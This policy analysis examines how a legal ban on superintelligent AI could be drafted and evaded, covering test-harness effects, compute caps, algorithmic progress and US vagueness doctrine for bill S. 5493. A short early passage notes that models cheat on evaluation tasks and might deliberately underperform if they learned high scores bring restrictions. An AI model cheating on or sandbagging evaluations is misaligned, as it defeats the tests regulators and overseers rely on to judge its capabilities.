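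### Scores that depend on the test

Capability tests avoid some of these problems because they measure the finished system, however a developer built it. But scores also depend on the test set-up. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see and remember. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A law banning systems that score above 90 per cent would allow the model with the first harness and ban it with the second.

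METR's results for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied even more. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Either choice is defensible, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task but may still be the kind of model a ban on dangerous AI is meant to cover.

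These differences arose even though nobody was trying to stay under a legal limit. Developers today usually want high scores, and a ban would give them a reason to want low ones. A company could test its model without useful tools, give it little time, or train it to do badly on the kind of question the law uses. The model might also underperform on its own if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

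A statute could prevent some of this by fixing the harness and the scoring method. But developers would then know exactly which conditions to prepare for, and a model could remain harmless under those conditions while customers ran it under better ones. The statute could instead count the best performance an independent evaluator can obtain, including after some further training. The words "can easily be modified to exhibit", in Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, would have had roughly this effect.

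A rule loses much of its certainty when it depends on the best performance evaluators can get from a model. The result varies with how skilled the evaluators are and how long they try, so a developer cannot calculate it beforehand. A lawful model could become unlawful a year later because somebody wrote a better harness. Publishing the test questions helps developers check their own models, but it also helps them train those models to fail. Keeping the questions secret makes both harder.

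### Evidence from accounting

The best-known evidence on how people respond to precise and imprecise commands comes from accounting, where managers often want to report higher or lower profits than a neutral reading of the books supports. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to recall clients who they believed had tried to manage their earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts and had required the client to adjust the accounts in 44 per cent of them.

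Managers gamed both precise and imprecise accounting standards, but in different ways. Under precise standards, they tended to structure transactions, arranging the underlying deal to meet the stated criteria. Under imprecise standards, they tended to leave the deal alone and rely on a favourable judgment about how to report it. Nelson and colleagues also found that auditors were less likely to demand an adjustment when managers used the method that suited the standard.

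The study is limited evidence of how often manipulation is attempted. It relied on memory, covered a single firm, and could include only attempts that the auditors had noticed. If manipulation is harder to recognise under a vague standard, the auditors would have had fewer such cases to report.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports an experiment that held a lease constant and changed only the accounting standard. A company that leases an aircraft for most of its useful life has in effect bought it with borrowed money, but managers often prefer to keep the debt off the balance sheet. The American rule of the time treated a lease as a purchase if, among other tests, the payments were worth at least 90 per cent of the asset's value, so a company could avoid that test by setting them at 89 per cent.

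*How Principles Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), by the economic consultancy Brattle, describes a study in which nearly 100 American financial reporting executives considered hypothetical leases. They reported less aggressively under the less precise standard. Brattle suggests that fear of litigation may explain why research on leases generally points this way. An executive who had met a numerical test could cite it in court, but one who had relied on a general principle would have to defend their judgment.

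Company accounts give less support to the idea. *The standard-setters' toolkit* examined retail and transport companies, which lease heavily, in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. The main study period covered the change in Australia and Britain from domestic to international accounting standards. Neither dropping the numerical tests nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the number of leases they reported as purchases. This may be because accountants kept using 90 per cent as a rule of thumb, so that the standard worked like a rule.

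These studies make it likely that AI companies would design projects to fit a numerical cap. They are weaker evidence that replacing the cap with general wording would reduce evasion, since a benefit appeared in the experiment but not in the company data. Accounting also differs from AI development in that companies sign many leases and can change the terms cheaply, while a training run may take months and its design affects how well the product works. A developer will redesign the run only if the permitted version is worth building.

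The small number of leading AI developers both helps and hinders enforcement. An agency that supervises five companies can study each one's plans far more closely than an auditor can study every lease. But if even one of the five exploits a gap, a fifth of the industry has avoided the ban. Large companies may also be harder to confront. The auditors in the 2002 study were more likely to require adjustments from small clients, perhaps because losing a large client would hurt more. A government agency doesn't depend on developers for fees, although it may depend on them for technical information and staff.

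### How companies game a standard

A company subject to a standard has less reason to redesign its project, because it can dispute what the words mean. In the American tax shelter business, a promoter finds a position that looks plausible on paper, and a lawyer sells the client an opinion that protects against penalties. Both hope that the tax authority never examines the transaction. AI developers could buy similar protection under a law that punishes recklessness, as S. 5493 does. If a respected consultant reported that a model speeds up research "modestly", that would help a manager deny having consciously ignored a risk.

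A company can benefit from delay even if it expects to lose in court. Suppose a developer earns money from a forbidden system for three years while its lawyers contest the meaning of "greatly accelerate". A court can confiscate the money, but the engineers will still know what they learned, and the system may already have helped design its successors. An early injunction would prevent this if a judge were willing to grant one before the meaning of the law was settled. A numerical cap leaves less to argue about, so a quick order is easier to obtain.

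Companies can also lobby whoever decides what a standard means. They lobby over rules too, but mainly while the legislature is choosing the threshold. With a standard, the lobbying continues over guidance, advisory boards and individual permits, which attract less public attention than a vote in Congress. If the new department under S. 5493 decided each year what counted as acceptable research assistance, the companies with the most at stake would have a reason to keep lobbying it.

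A corporate lawyer who writes about AI safety says that people she knows who worked on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI complained that successive drafts became weaker after comments from the large developers. By her account, those who objected could give way or risk delays and a code that the companies refused to sign. Her account is second-hand and one-sided, and it concerns a voluntary code, which needs companies' consent in a way that a criminal law doesn't. She thinks the pressure would be stronger over a binding law.

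### Defining a ban by its outcome

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a post by the same lawyer, set off a debate in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. She objected to proposals that would ban whatever AI "could lead to human extinction". In her view, such a law could not apply until after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She also feared that a ban would follow the EU's AI Act and rely on fines that companies treat as a business expense. She wrote that multinationals already avoid perhaps 80 per cent of what tax law is meant to achieve while keeping books that prove they acted legally, and that an "80% avoided" ban on dangerous AI would be a failure.

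Her argument about timing goes too far. "Could lead to extinction" describes what a system is capable of, and an agency can in principle judge that before anything happens, as it would in a licensing system. The difficulty is proving that the system has that capability, which is also the problem with the disempowerment test in S. 5493. Some readers also questioned whether the kind of proposal she criticized was common. One said that most proposals he had seen limited training compute or chips, and she agreed that her original claim had probably been too broad.

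She wanted precise limits on precursors rather than outcomes, enforced by strict liability, which means punishment without proof of intent or carelessness. She modelled these limits on nuclear agreements with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is looser than she suggests, because the plutonium and uranium quantities guide international inspectors and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports, so neither is itself a prohibition. The figures also rest on physics, which does not change when a government adopts them.

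Her own examples for AI were the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically. She offered them only as illustrations, but they show how hard the task is. They are more like the precursor list in S. 5493 than like 8 kilograms of plutonium. To make them as precise as the plutonium figure, a drafter would need a test and a passing score for each, and developers could then prepare for those tests. She predicted that policymakers left to themselves would choose compute caps and that the industry would exploit them, but the capability thresholds she preferred have the same weakness.

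A commenter called Harold, a lawyer working in Tokyo, questioned her assumption that companies will always get away with following only the letter of the law. In his experience, Japan's National Tax Agency deliberately leaves some legal boundaries ambiguous and decides when a breach of the law's spirit counts as a breach of the law. It also publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers. Officials take those answers seriously, but the answers do not protect a company that exploits a loophole in bad faith. Harold thought the agency's professionalism kept this power from leading to corruption or instability, and that an AI authority could work similarly.

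This is one practitioner's impression, and he also said that multinationals dislike the Japanese system. But it does identify why wording alone cannot make a vague prohibition deter planning. The officials who interpret it must also be competent, consistent and willing to refuse powerful companies, or it gives those companies more to argue about. The new department in S. 5493 would open with no track record, and developers would probably test it early.

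A tax authority also has advantages that an AI authority would lack. It sees thousands of similar arrangements, so its officials learn what abuse looks like. If it misses a scheme, it can often recover the money years later. An AI authority would see a few projects, each somewhat different from the last, and could not undo the worst outcome.

The lawyer's main reply was that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with weaker laws. Harold answered that any global treaty needs enough power to catch companies that do this, whether its terms are precise or vague. Precise terms probably still help, because governments that distrust each other can check a count of chips more easily than they can agree on whether a foreign laboratory has violated the spirit of a ban.

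## Keeping up with new ways of building AI

A compute cap can become ineffective even if every developer obeys it and nobody looks for loopholes. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better training data, so developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. A system that would exceed a cap of 10^26 operations if built this year may fall well below it if built in two years.

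The table applies four published rates of improvement to an ability that takes 10^26 training operations today. It shows when the training run would fit under the 10^24 cap in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, and how long the run would take on sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^24 is enough | Time on sixteen H100s after two years |
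|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years | 22 years |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years | 5.5 years |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years | 9 months |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years | 3 weeks |

After two years at 3× a year, this run is still above the treaty's cap, and a hidden cluster would need decades to complete it. After two years at 60×, the run is far below the cap, and a hidden cluster could finish it in three weeks.

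### Where the rates come from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the figure of about 3× a year in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict text. They fitted a formula in which a model's error shrinks as the model and its training data grow, and in which each year of research has the same effect as enlarging both. They found that the compute needed for a given level of error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to between 5.3× and 1.8× a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, not later stages such as fine-tuning.

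Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities instead of text prediction. The team, mostly from the research organisation Epoch AI, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the team estimated *k* at 0.168. A year of research therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of *k* comes from only twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. Taken separately, the generations give 5×, 4× and 20×, and the full uncertainty range is 1× to 50×.

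The two highest rates come from a MIRI researcher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×, so neither summary is precise.

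A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* first blamed the high figures on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute. Removing them lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. The critic and the researcher nevertheless made similar forecasts for the following year. The researcher expected the compute needed for a particular benchmark score to fall about twentyfold, and the critic expected it to fall about thirteenfold.

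The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match an ability with less compute once somebody has reached it. Catch-up can be fast because later developers can train on the first model's output, and some train specifically for the benchmarks. For a ban, catch-up is probably the right measure for abilities that existing models have. But an effective cap would slow catch-up on abilities that nobody has reached, since no one could lawfully build the large model that others would copy.

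The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that some innovations save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Most of the measured gain came from replacing an older network design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. If so, a low cap might last longer than the general trend implies, because developers under it couldn't get the full benefit of methods that need scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this result some weight, but notes that the experiments were tiny and the conclusion extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.

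The Epoch AI article gives a guess of around 10× a year for the true rate, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, and attributes much of the progress to better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×. A legislature that asked experts how fast its cap would lose its effect could therefore get answers that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### A newer model with less compute

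A more capable model does not always take more compute to train than the one before it. OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much as their predecessors. If GPT-5 had continued the pattern, its pre-training would have needed about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, while outperforming it on useful tasks such as coding.

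OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, where new techniques for teaching models to reason let developers match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. If a legislature had set a cap at GPT-4.5's level to prevent better models, GPT-5 would probably have been lawful.

This comparison covers only the final training run. If one also counts the experiments that led up to it, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the law counts those experiments. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so the reversal may have been temporary.

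Outsiders often cannot make such comparisons. Epoch AI notes that the training compute of many models is unknown, and that there is too little public data on post-training to show a trend. There seem to be no reliable outside estimates for the closed models that lead the field in 2026. Unless a law requires developers to disclose these figures, officials will have trouble working out how much an old cap has weakened.

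### What the treaty's drafters concede

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but they concede that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. From the estimate of 3× a year, they infer that the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would also shrink threefold each year. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous.

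A graphics card in a home computer performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would be within the card's yearly capacity in about nine years. At 16× a year it would take less than four years, and at 60× about two and a half. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

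The drafters are especially concerned about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could arrive with little warning. Methods other than deep learning, the approach behind current leading models, might need so little compute that the cap would be irrelevant. Running a finished model for longer might also produce dangerous abilities, and a training cap doesn't count that compute. However, Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, notes that this might require a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

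The treaty restricts research partly to slow this decay. Barnett expects that governments will need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### How general wording drifts

A ban on AI that "exceeds human abilities across most domains" does not mention any method of building AI, so engineers can't make the ban obsolete just by finding a cheaper method. But its scope can still change, because "human abilities" has no fixed measure.

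Programmers now work with AI assistants, and what they can do depends on how good the assistants are. If a court compares an AI system with people who use the latest tools, the system may never outperform them, because those people could use the system itself. If the court compares it with unaided people, the threshold may fall as people stop practising skills they leave to machines. A statute could specify unaided people as of 2026 as the comparison, but in 2035 the parties would struggle to prove what those people could do.

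People's expectations of AI change too. Many people regarded chess as a mark of high intelligence until computers became better at it than any human. A judge who has used very capable AI for ten years might find it ordinary and reserve the word "superintelligence" for something more impressive than the legislators had in mind. Textualist judges try to avoid this by reading words as people understood them when the law passed, but in 2026 people did not agree on what "superintelligence" meant.

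Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues noted in 2025, which limits their use to courts and agencies looking for a firmer measure. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), where *x* is the model's lead over the difficulty of the benchmark, on a suitable scale. A model with a lead of 4 scores 98.2 per cent. Doubling the lead to 8 raises the score to 99.97 per cent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. An expert witness who relied on that benchmark could not tell whether a system was slightly or vastly better than people.

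Precedent can settle a standard's meaning only if prosecutors bring cases and courts decide them, and with five developers there may be no cases. Even the law on common offences can stay unclear for decades. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has used the phrase "exceeds authorized access" since 1986, and appeals courts disagreed about its meaning until the Supreme Court resolved the main dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

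Some rulings would also stay useful longer than others. If a court ruled that to "automate" research means to replace people throughout a project, developers could apply that ruling to any future model. A ruling that a 70 per cent speed-up over 2025 methods is "great" would help much less in 2030, when nobody would still be using those methods.

### How long an update takes

The table gives a fast and a slow example of how long legislatures, agencies and courts take to change or settle the law. For each period, it shows how far the compute needed for a fixed ability would fall at 3× a year, and how much longer the tasks that AI can complete would become. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR's measure of task length has doubled every four to seven months. The table uses seven months.

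| Route | Example | Time taken | Fall in compute needed | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | USA PATRIOT Act, from the attacks of 11 September 2001 to enactment | 45 days | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force (2021–24) | 3 years 3 months | 36-fold | 48-fold |
| Agency rule | US export limits, extended to redesigned Nvidia chips (2022–23) | 1 year | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
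| Agency rule | Federal Trade Commission's revision of its children's online privacy rule (2019–25) | 5 years 6 months | 420-fold | 690-fold |
| Court decision | Rio mp3 player case, from lawsuit to appeal ruling (1998–99) | 8 months | 2.1-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Court decision | *Van Buren*, from the defendant's conduct to the Supreme Court's ruling (2015–21) | 5 years 9 months | 550-fold | 930-fold |

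Each route can be fast or slow, so choosing one does not guarantee that the law keeps up. Congress can act within weeks of a shock, but a ban on superintelligence cannot rely on this, because the shock might be the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent. A quick court ruling may not adapt the law either. In the Rio case, the judges read the statute literally and left the gap open.

Delay can also weaken a numerical threshold before it takes effect. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act's 10^25 threshold in December 2023, and the duties attached to it began to apply in August 2025. In those twenty months, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about sixfold at a rate of 3× a year, or about a hundredfold at 16×.

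### When a standard adapts better

In *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi (2007) analyse how specific a law should be when conditions change. A detailed law takes more effort to write but less to apply, so detail is more worthwhile when there are many cases. Rapid change favours general wording because it leaves less time for the savings to make up for the initial effort.

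The invented costs from the earlier comparison of rules and standards illustrate this. The rule cost 18 more to write than the standard and saved 0.98 for each actor who had to find out what the law required. If the rule lasts five years, it recovers the extra cost with about four actors a year. If it becomes obsolete after six months, it needs about 37 actors a year. Five developers with one project each per year would justify writing the rule if it lasted five years, but not if it lasted six months.

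This supports the common claim that standards suit a fast-moving technology, but the arithmetic assumes that replacing a rule costs as much as writing it did. If officials only had to adjust a cap for measured progress, each revision might cost 2 instead of 20. Two revisions a year would then cost 4, and after the initial drafting the rule would again break even at about four actors a year. The arithmetic also assumes that a standard needs no maintenance, which is doubtful if its measure of human ability keeps changing.

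A standard has a clear advantage when the method of building AI changes suddenly. If a laboratory built a dangerous system with only 10^21 operations, the treaty's cap would not apply, but a standard banning AI that could disempower humanity would cover the system immediately.

Someone would still have to apply the standard in time. That is realistic if there are few projects, the decision-maker understands the technology, and a decision takes less time than the danger takes to develop. METR's investigation of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell 16-fold a year, it would fall by less than half in eleven weeks. An expert agency with a handful of projects to oversee could therefore base its decisions on fairly current evidence, unlike a jury that first encountered the technology at a trial four years later.

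A generally worded standard does not help officials find a secret project. If people could train a dangerous model on a home computer, the standard would still make it illegal, but inspectors would have little idea where to look.

### Lowering a cap on a schedule

A rule can handle steady progress if its numerical limit changes on a schedule. For example, a statute could divide the cap by three each year, so a cap of 10^24 operations would fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. Developers could still plan ahead because they would know every future limit.

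The main difficulty is choosing the rate. If the legislature assumes 3× a year and the true rate is 6×, the cap will be four times too high after two years. If it assumes 16× and the true rate is 3×, the cap will be about 28 times too low and will stop more harmless work than necessary.

An agency could instead measure progress and revise the cap at fixed intervals. Each cap must stay safe until the next one takes effect, so officials would have to set it below the dangerous level by a factor of *r*^*T*, where *r* is the yearly rate of progress and *T* is the number of years from the measurement until the next cap takes effect. If *r* is 16, a cap that must last a year needs a margin of 16, while one that must last three months needs only 2. If adopting each yearly revision took another year, the margin would have to be 256.

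The US government has revised a limit on computing power almost this often. In January 2001 it raised the performance threshold for exporting computers to a group of countries including China and Russia from 28,000 to 85,000 million theoretical operations a second, and a year later to 190,000. But these changes relaxed the law, which manufacturers wanted. AI developers would have reason to oppose each cut in a training cap. A statute could make delay less useful to them by letting each cut take effect automatically unless Congress voted to stop it. Under S. 2938, by contrast, a new definition needs congressional approval. Constitutional limits on delegation may restrict how much of this decision Congress can leave to an agency.

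Each cut to the cap would also restrict a larger number of harmless projects. If officials lowered the cap because language models had become more efficient, a weather model would have to meet the new limit even if its own methods had not improved. Separate caps for different kinds of system could avoid this, but would give developers a reason to present general-purpose systems as specialised ones.

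A schedule can also fail if progress accelerates between revisions. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations, even with no growth in computing power or human staff. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in that result, so measuring it better would help forecasters and the officials who set a cap.

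A statute could require an extra review whenever capabilities started to improve faster. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues tested a way of detecting this on artificial data. Under realistic conditions, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of trials in which the pace had not changed. An agency that cut the cap after every alarm would often cut it needlessly. It could avoid most of those mistakes by having experts investigate each alarm first, but this would delay any change to the cap by several weeks.

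## What courts will accept in a criminal ban

General wording can cover ways of building AI that nobody has invented yet, but American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. No court has ruled on a ban on superintelligence, so the conclusions below about S. 5493, the Sanders and Casar bill, are predictions based on cases about other subjects.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

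The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal law violates this guarantee if it is so vague that it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or guides officials so little that it invites arbitrary enforcement. A company with a large legal department may need little help understanding what a ban prohibits, but it still needs protection from prosecutors who could choose arbitrarily whom to charge.

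Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. That offence normally carried up to ten years in prison, but a federal statute set a minimum of fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The statute listed burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government argued that this catch-all clause covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

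The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the catch-all because it combined two uncertainties. Judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined "ordinary case" of the crime, whatever the defendant had done, and the statute gave no method for imagining it. They also had to decide how much risk was enough by comparing the crime with the four listed crimes, which vary widely in risk themselves. For example, an ordinary burglar might enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a second statute with the same two features.

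Precedent does not always make a standard clearer, though supporters of standards often expect it to. Between 2007 and *Johnson*, the Court interpreted the catch-all clause four times without finding a test that worked for the next crime. In *Johnson*, it treated those failures as evidence that the clause was hopelessly vague. Lower courts had also applied the clause to many different crimes. A ban that concerned five AI developers would give judges far fewer cases to learn from.

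Clear examples do not necessarily save a vague law. The U.S. Supreme Court said this in response to the government's argument that some crimes are obviously dangerous. In 1921 it had struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate" for groceries, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. The sponsors of a superintelligence ban therefore can't defend it merely by describing a machine that everyone would agree is superintelligent.

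The Court still allowed some laws that rely on judgment, saying that terms such as "substantial risk" are generally acceptable when a court applies them to what a defendant did on a particular occasion.

### Why courts tolerate more vagueness in business law

In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance requiring a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers along with records and jewellery, had sued before the village tried to punish it.

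The Court's reasons in the Flipside case would help the government defend an AI ban. Business laws often cover a narrow subject, and companies have to plan, so courts can expect them to read the law before they act. Companies may also be able to ask officials what the law means. Flipside could have done this but sued instead. The Court added that it tolerates more imprecision when penalties are civil, and that requiring knowledge or intent can make up for some vagueness.

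However, the ordinance's maximum fine was $500 per day of violation. The village admitted that the law was "quasi-criminal", and the Court found it clear enough as applied to Flipside even under the test for criminal laws. A ban that can send a manager to prison for 20 years carries a much heavier penalty.

Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes the categories in *Hoffman Estates* as blunt, and S. 5493 fits several of them at once. It is a criminal law, which calls for strict review, but it also regulates business and requires recklessness, which call for more lenient review. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a city law against loitering, and three of the justices in the majority stressed that the law neither dealt simply with business nor required a guilty state of mind. An AI company would have a weaker complaint than the people subject to Chicago's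 law. But S. 5493 would also apply to individuals who work alone, and a court could not assume that a hobbyist has a lawyer.

Courts apply the test even more strictly if a law threatens free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a developer might argue that a ban on distributing AI models restricts speech. The research restrictions in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would be more open to a First Amendment challenge if Congress made them criminal law, because they could prohibit papers and lectures.

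### "Most domains" and "could lead to"

Common Dreams quotes the sponsors' definition of superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". This phrase is safer than the clause in *Johnson* because a court applying it would be judging a system that exists, and could order tests and hear experts.

In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an imprecise but comprehensible standard from a provision with no core of meaning. "Most domains" has a core, since it would include a system that outperformed every specialist in nearly every field and exclude a chess program. But whether a system is covered depends on which domains are counted, and a prosecutor could choose them. This is mainly a problem of arbitrary enforcement, which Congress could reduce by listing the domains or telling an agency to do so.

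A court would probably reject a facial challenge, which is an attempt to invalidate this definition for everyone. That prediction is uncertain partly because the Supreme Court's test has changed. *Hoffman Estates* required a facial challenger to show that a law was vague in all its applications. *Johnson* later rejected the idea that a few clear applications are enough to make a vague law constitutional. Even if a facial challenge failed, a defendant whose system was near the boundary could still argue that the law was too vague in that case.

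The phrase "could lead to" is harder to defend. According to Reason, S. 5493 uses it to define the precursor characteristics that a system is forbidden to have. A judge who applied that phrase alone would have to imagine what later engineers might build with, say, a better method of storing memories, decide how likely superintelligence must be before it "could" result, and define superintelligence.

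The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar question about Johnson's shotgun. It could not tell whether the risk of possessing the gun included crimes the owner might later commit with it, or how remote those crimes could be. Justice Thomas agreed that Johnson should win but would have decided the case by ordinary interpretation. He reasoned that possessing a gun endangers others only if someone then chooses to do something more. Similarly, a memory method leads to superintelligence only if other people go on to build a superintelligent system.

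The government's best reply would be that the bill lists six characteristics, all of which belong to real systems. If the list is exhaustive, "could lead to" only explains why Congress chose those six, and a court doesn't have to estimate anything. Courts sometimes save a law by reading it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague ban on depriving people of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks.

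The list may not help much if it contains only examples. In *Johnson*, the Court repeated Justice Scalia's illustration that "shades of red" is clear enough by itself but confusing after a list that includes navy blue. The precursor list includes both deceiving humans, which a fairly ordinary chatbot might do, and helping to design nuclear weapons. A developer could not infer from those two how dangerous an unlisted characteristic has to be.

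A court could also strike out the general phrase and keep the list, as happened in *Johnson*, where the four named crimes remained in force. The ban would then lose the words most likely to cover a danger its sponsors had not foreseen. The listed phrase "greatly accelerate" would be more likely to survive, because it applies a matter of degree to an existing system, though defendants could object that it sets no baseline.

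### What recklessness changes

Requiring criminal intent helps with fair notice because it protects people who had no idea they might be doing what the law forbids. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court found the phrase "marketed for use" with drugs very clear, since a shopkeeper can hardly market something for a use without intending that use. S. 5493 requires only recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent.

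How much a recklessness requirement protects developers depends on the phrase it accompanies. If the ban covers work that "could" lead to superintelligence, the requirement excludes almost nothing, because a manager who thinks that a new memory method has a 5 per cent chance of leading there is already certain that it could. The requirement protects developers more if the ban covers a model that "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains", because the prosecutor must prove that the manager was aware of a substantial risk that this particular model would pass that level.

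Public warnings might supply some of the proof. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer who supports the bill, as saying that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe" on the current path. A jury might infer from such warnings that managers at leading companies know of the danger. But knowing that AI poses a general danger is different from knowing that one's own model has a forbidden characteristic, and a careful judge would require proof that the defendant knew the latter.

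A stronger intent requirement can sometimes save a vague statute. In *Screws v. United States* (1945), a Georgia sheriff who had beaten a prisoner to death challenged a statute against "willfully" depriving people of their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court upheld the statute by reading "willfully" to require an intent to deprive someone of a right that the Constitution or earlier decisions had made definite. Someone who set out to violate such a right could hardly complain of unfair surprise. No earlier decisions have made "superintelligence" definite, so the same approach would not work in the first prosecution under S. 5493.

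Congress could instead require proof that developers knew they were breaking the law. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law can be a defence to some tax crimes, even if it is unreasonable. Requiring such proof would largely solve the problem of notice, but it would reward companies for persuading themselves that their projects were lawful. Requirements of intent also do little to prevent arbitrary enforcement, because if a dozen companies have all knowingly built systems that might "greatly accelerate" research, a prosecutor can still choose to charge only one.

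### Letting an agency fill in the content

Congress can also have an agency define the crime before anyone commits it. The leading case is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Permanently adding a drug to the list of controlled substances was slow, and makers of new drugs could sell them in the meantime. Congress therefore let the Attorney General add a drug for up to eighteen months if necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General had to consider the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, and publish a notice thirty days ahead.

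The government prosecuted Daniel and Lyrissa Touby for making Euphoria, a drug that officials had listed in this way. The Toubys argued that only Congress may create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Congress must normally give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court did not decide whether a power to define crimes requires more specific guidance, because the limits on the Attorney General were specific enough either way.

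An AI statute could follow the same pattern by letting the new department add a training method or a measurable ability to a prohibited list if it found an imminent danger under criteria set by Congress. Those general criteria would guide the department, and developers would have to obey the list. Thirty days' notice might be too long for AI, since a developer could finish a training run before the ban began. The list would also omit any danger the department had not noticed, a gap Congress has tried to narrow for drugs with a law on chemical analogues.

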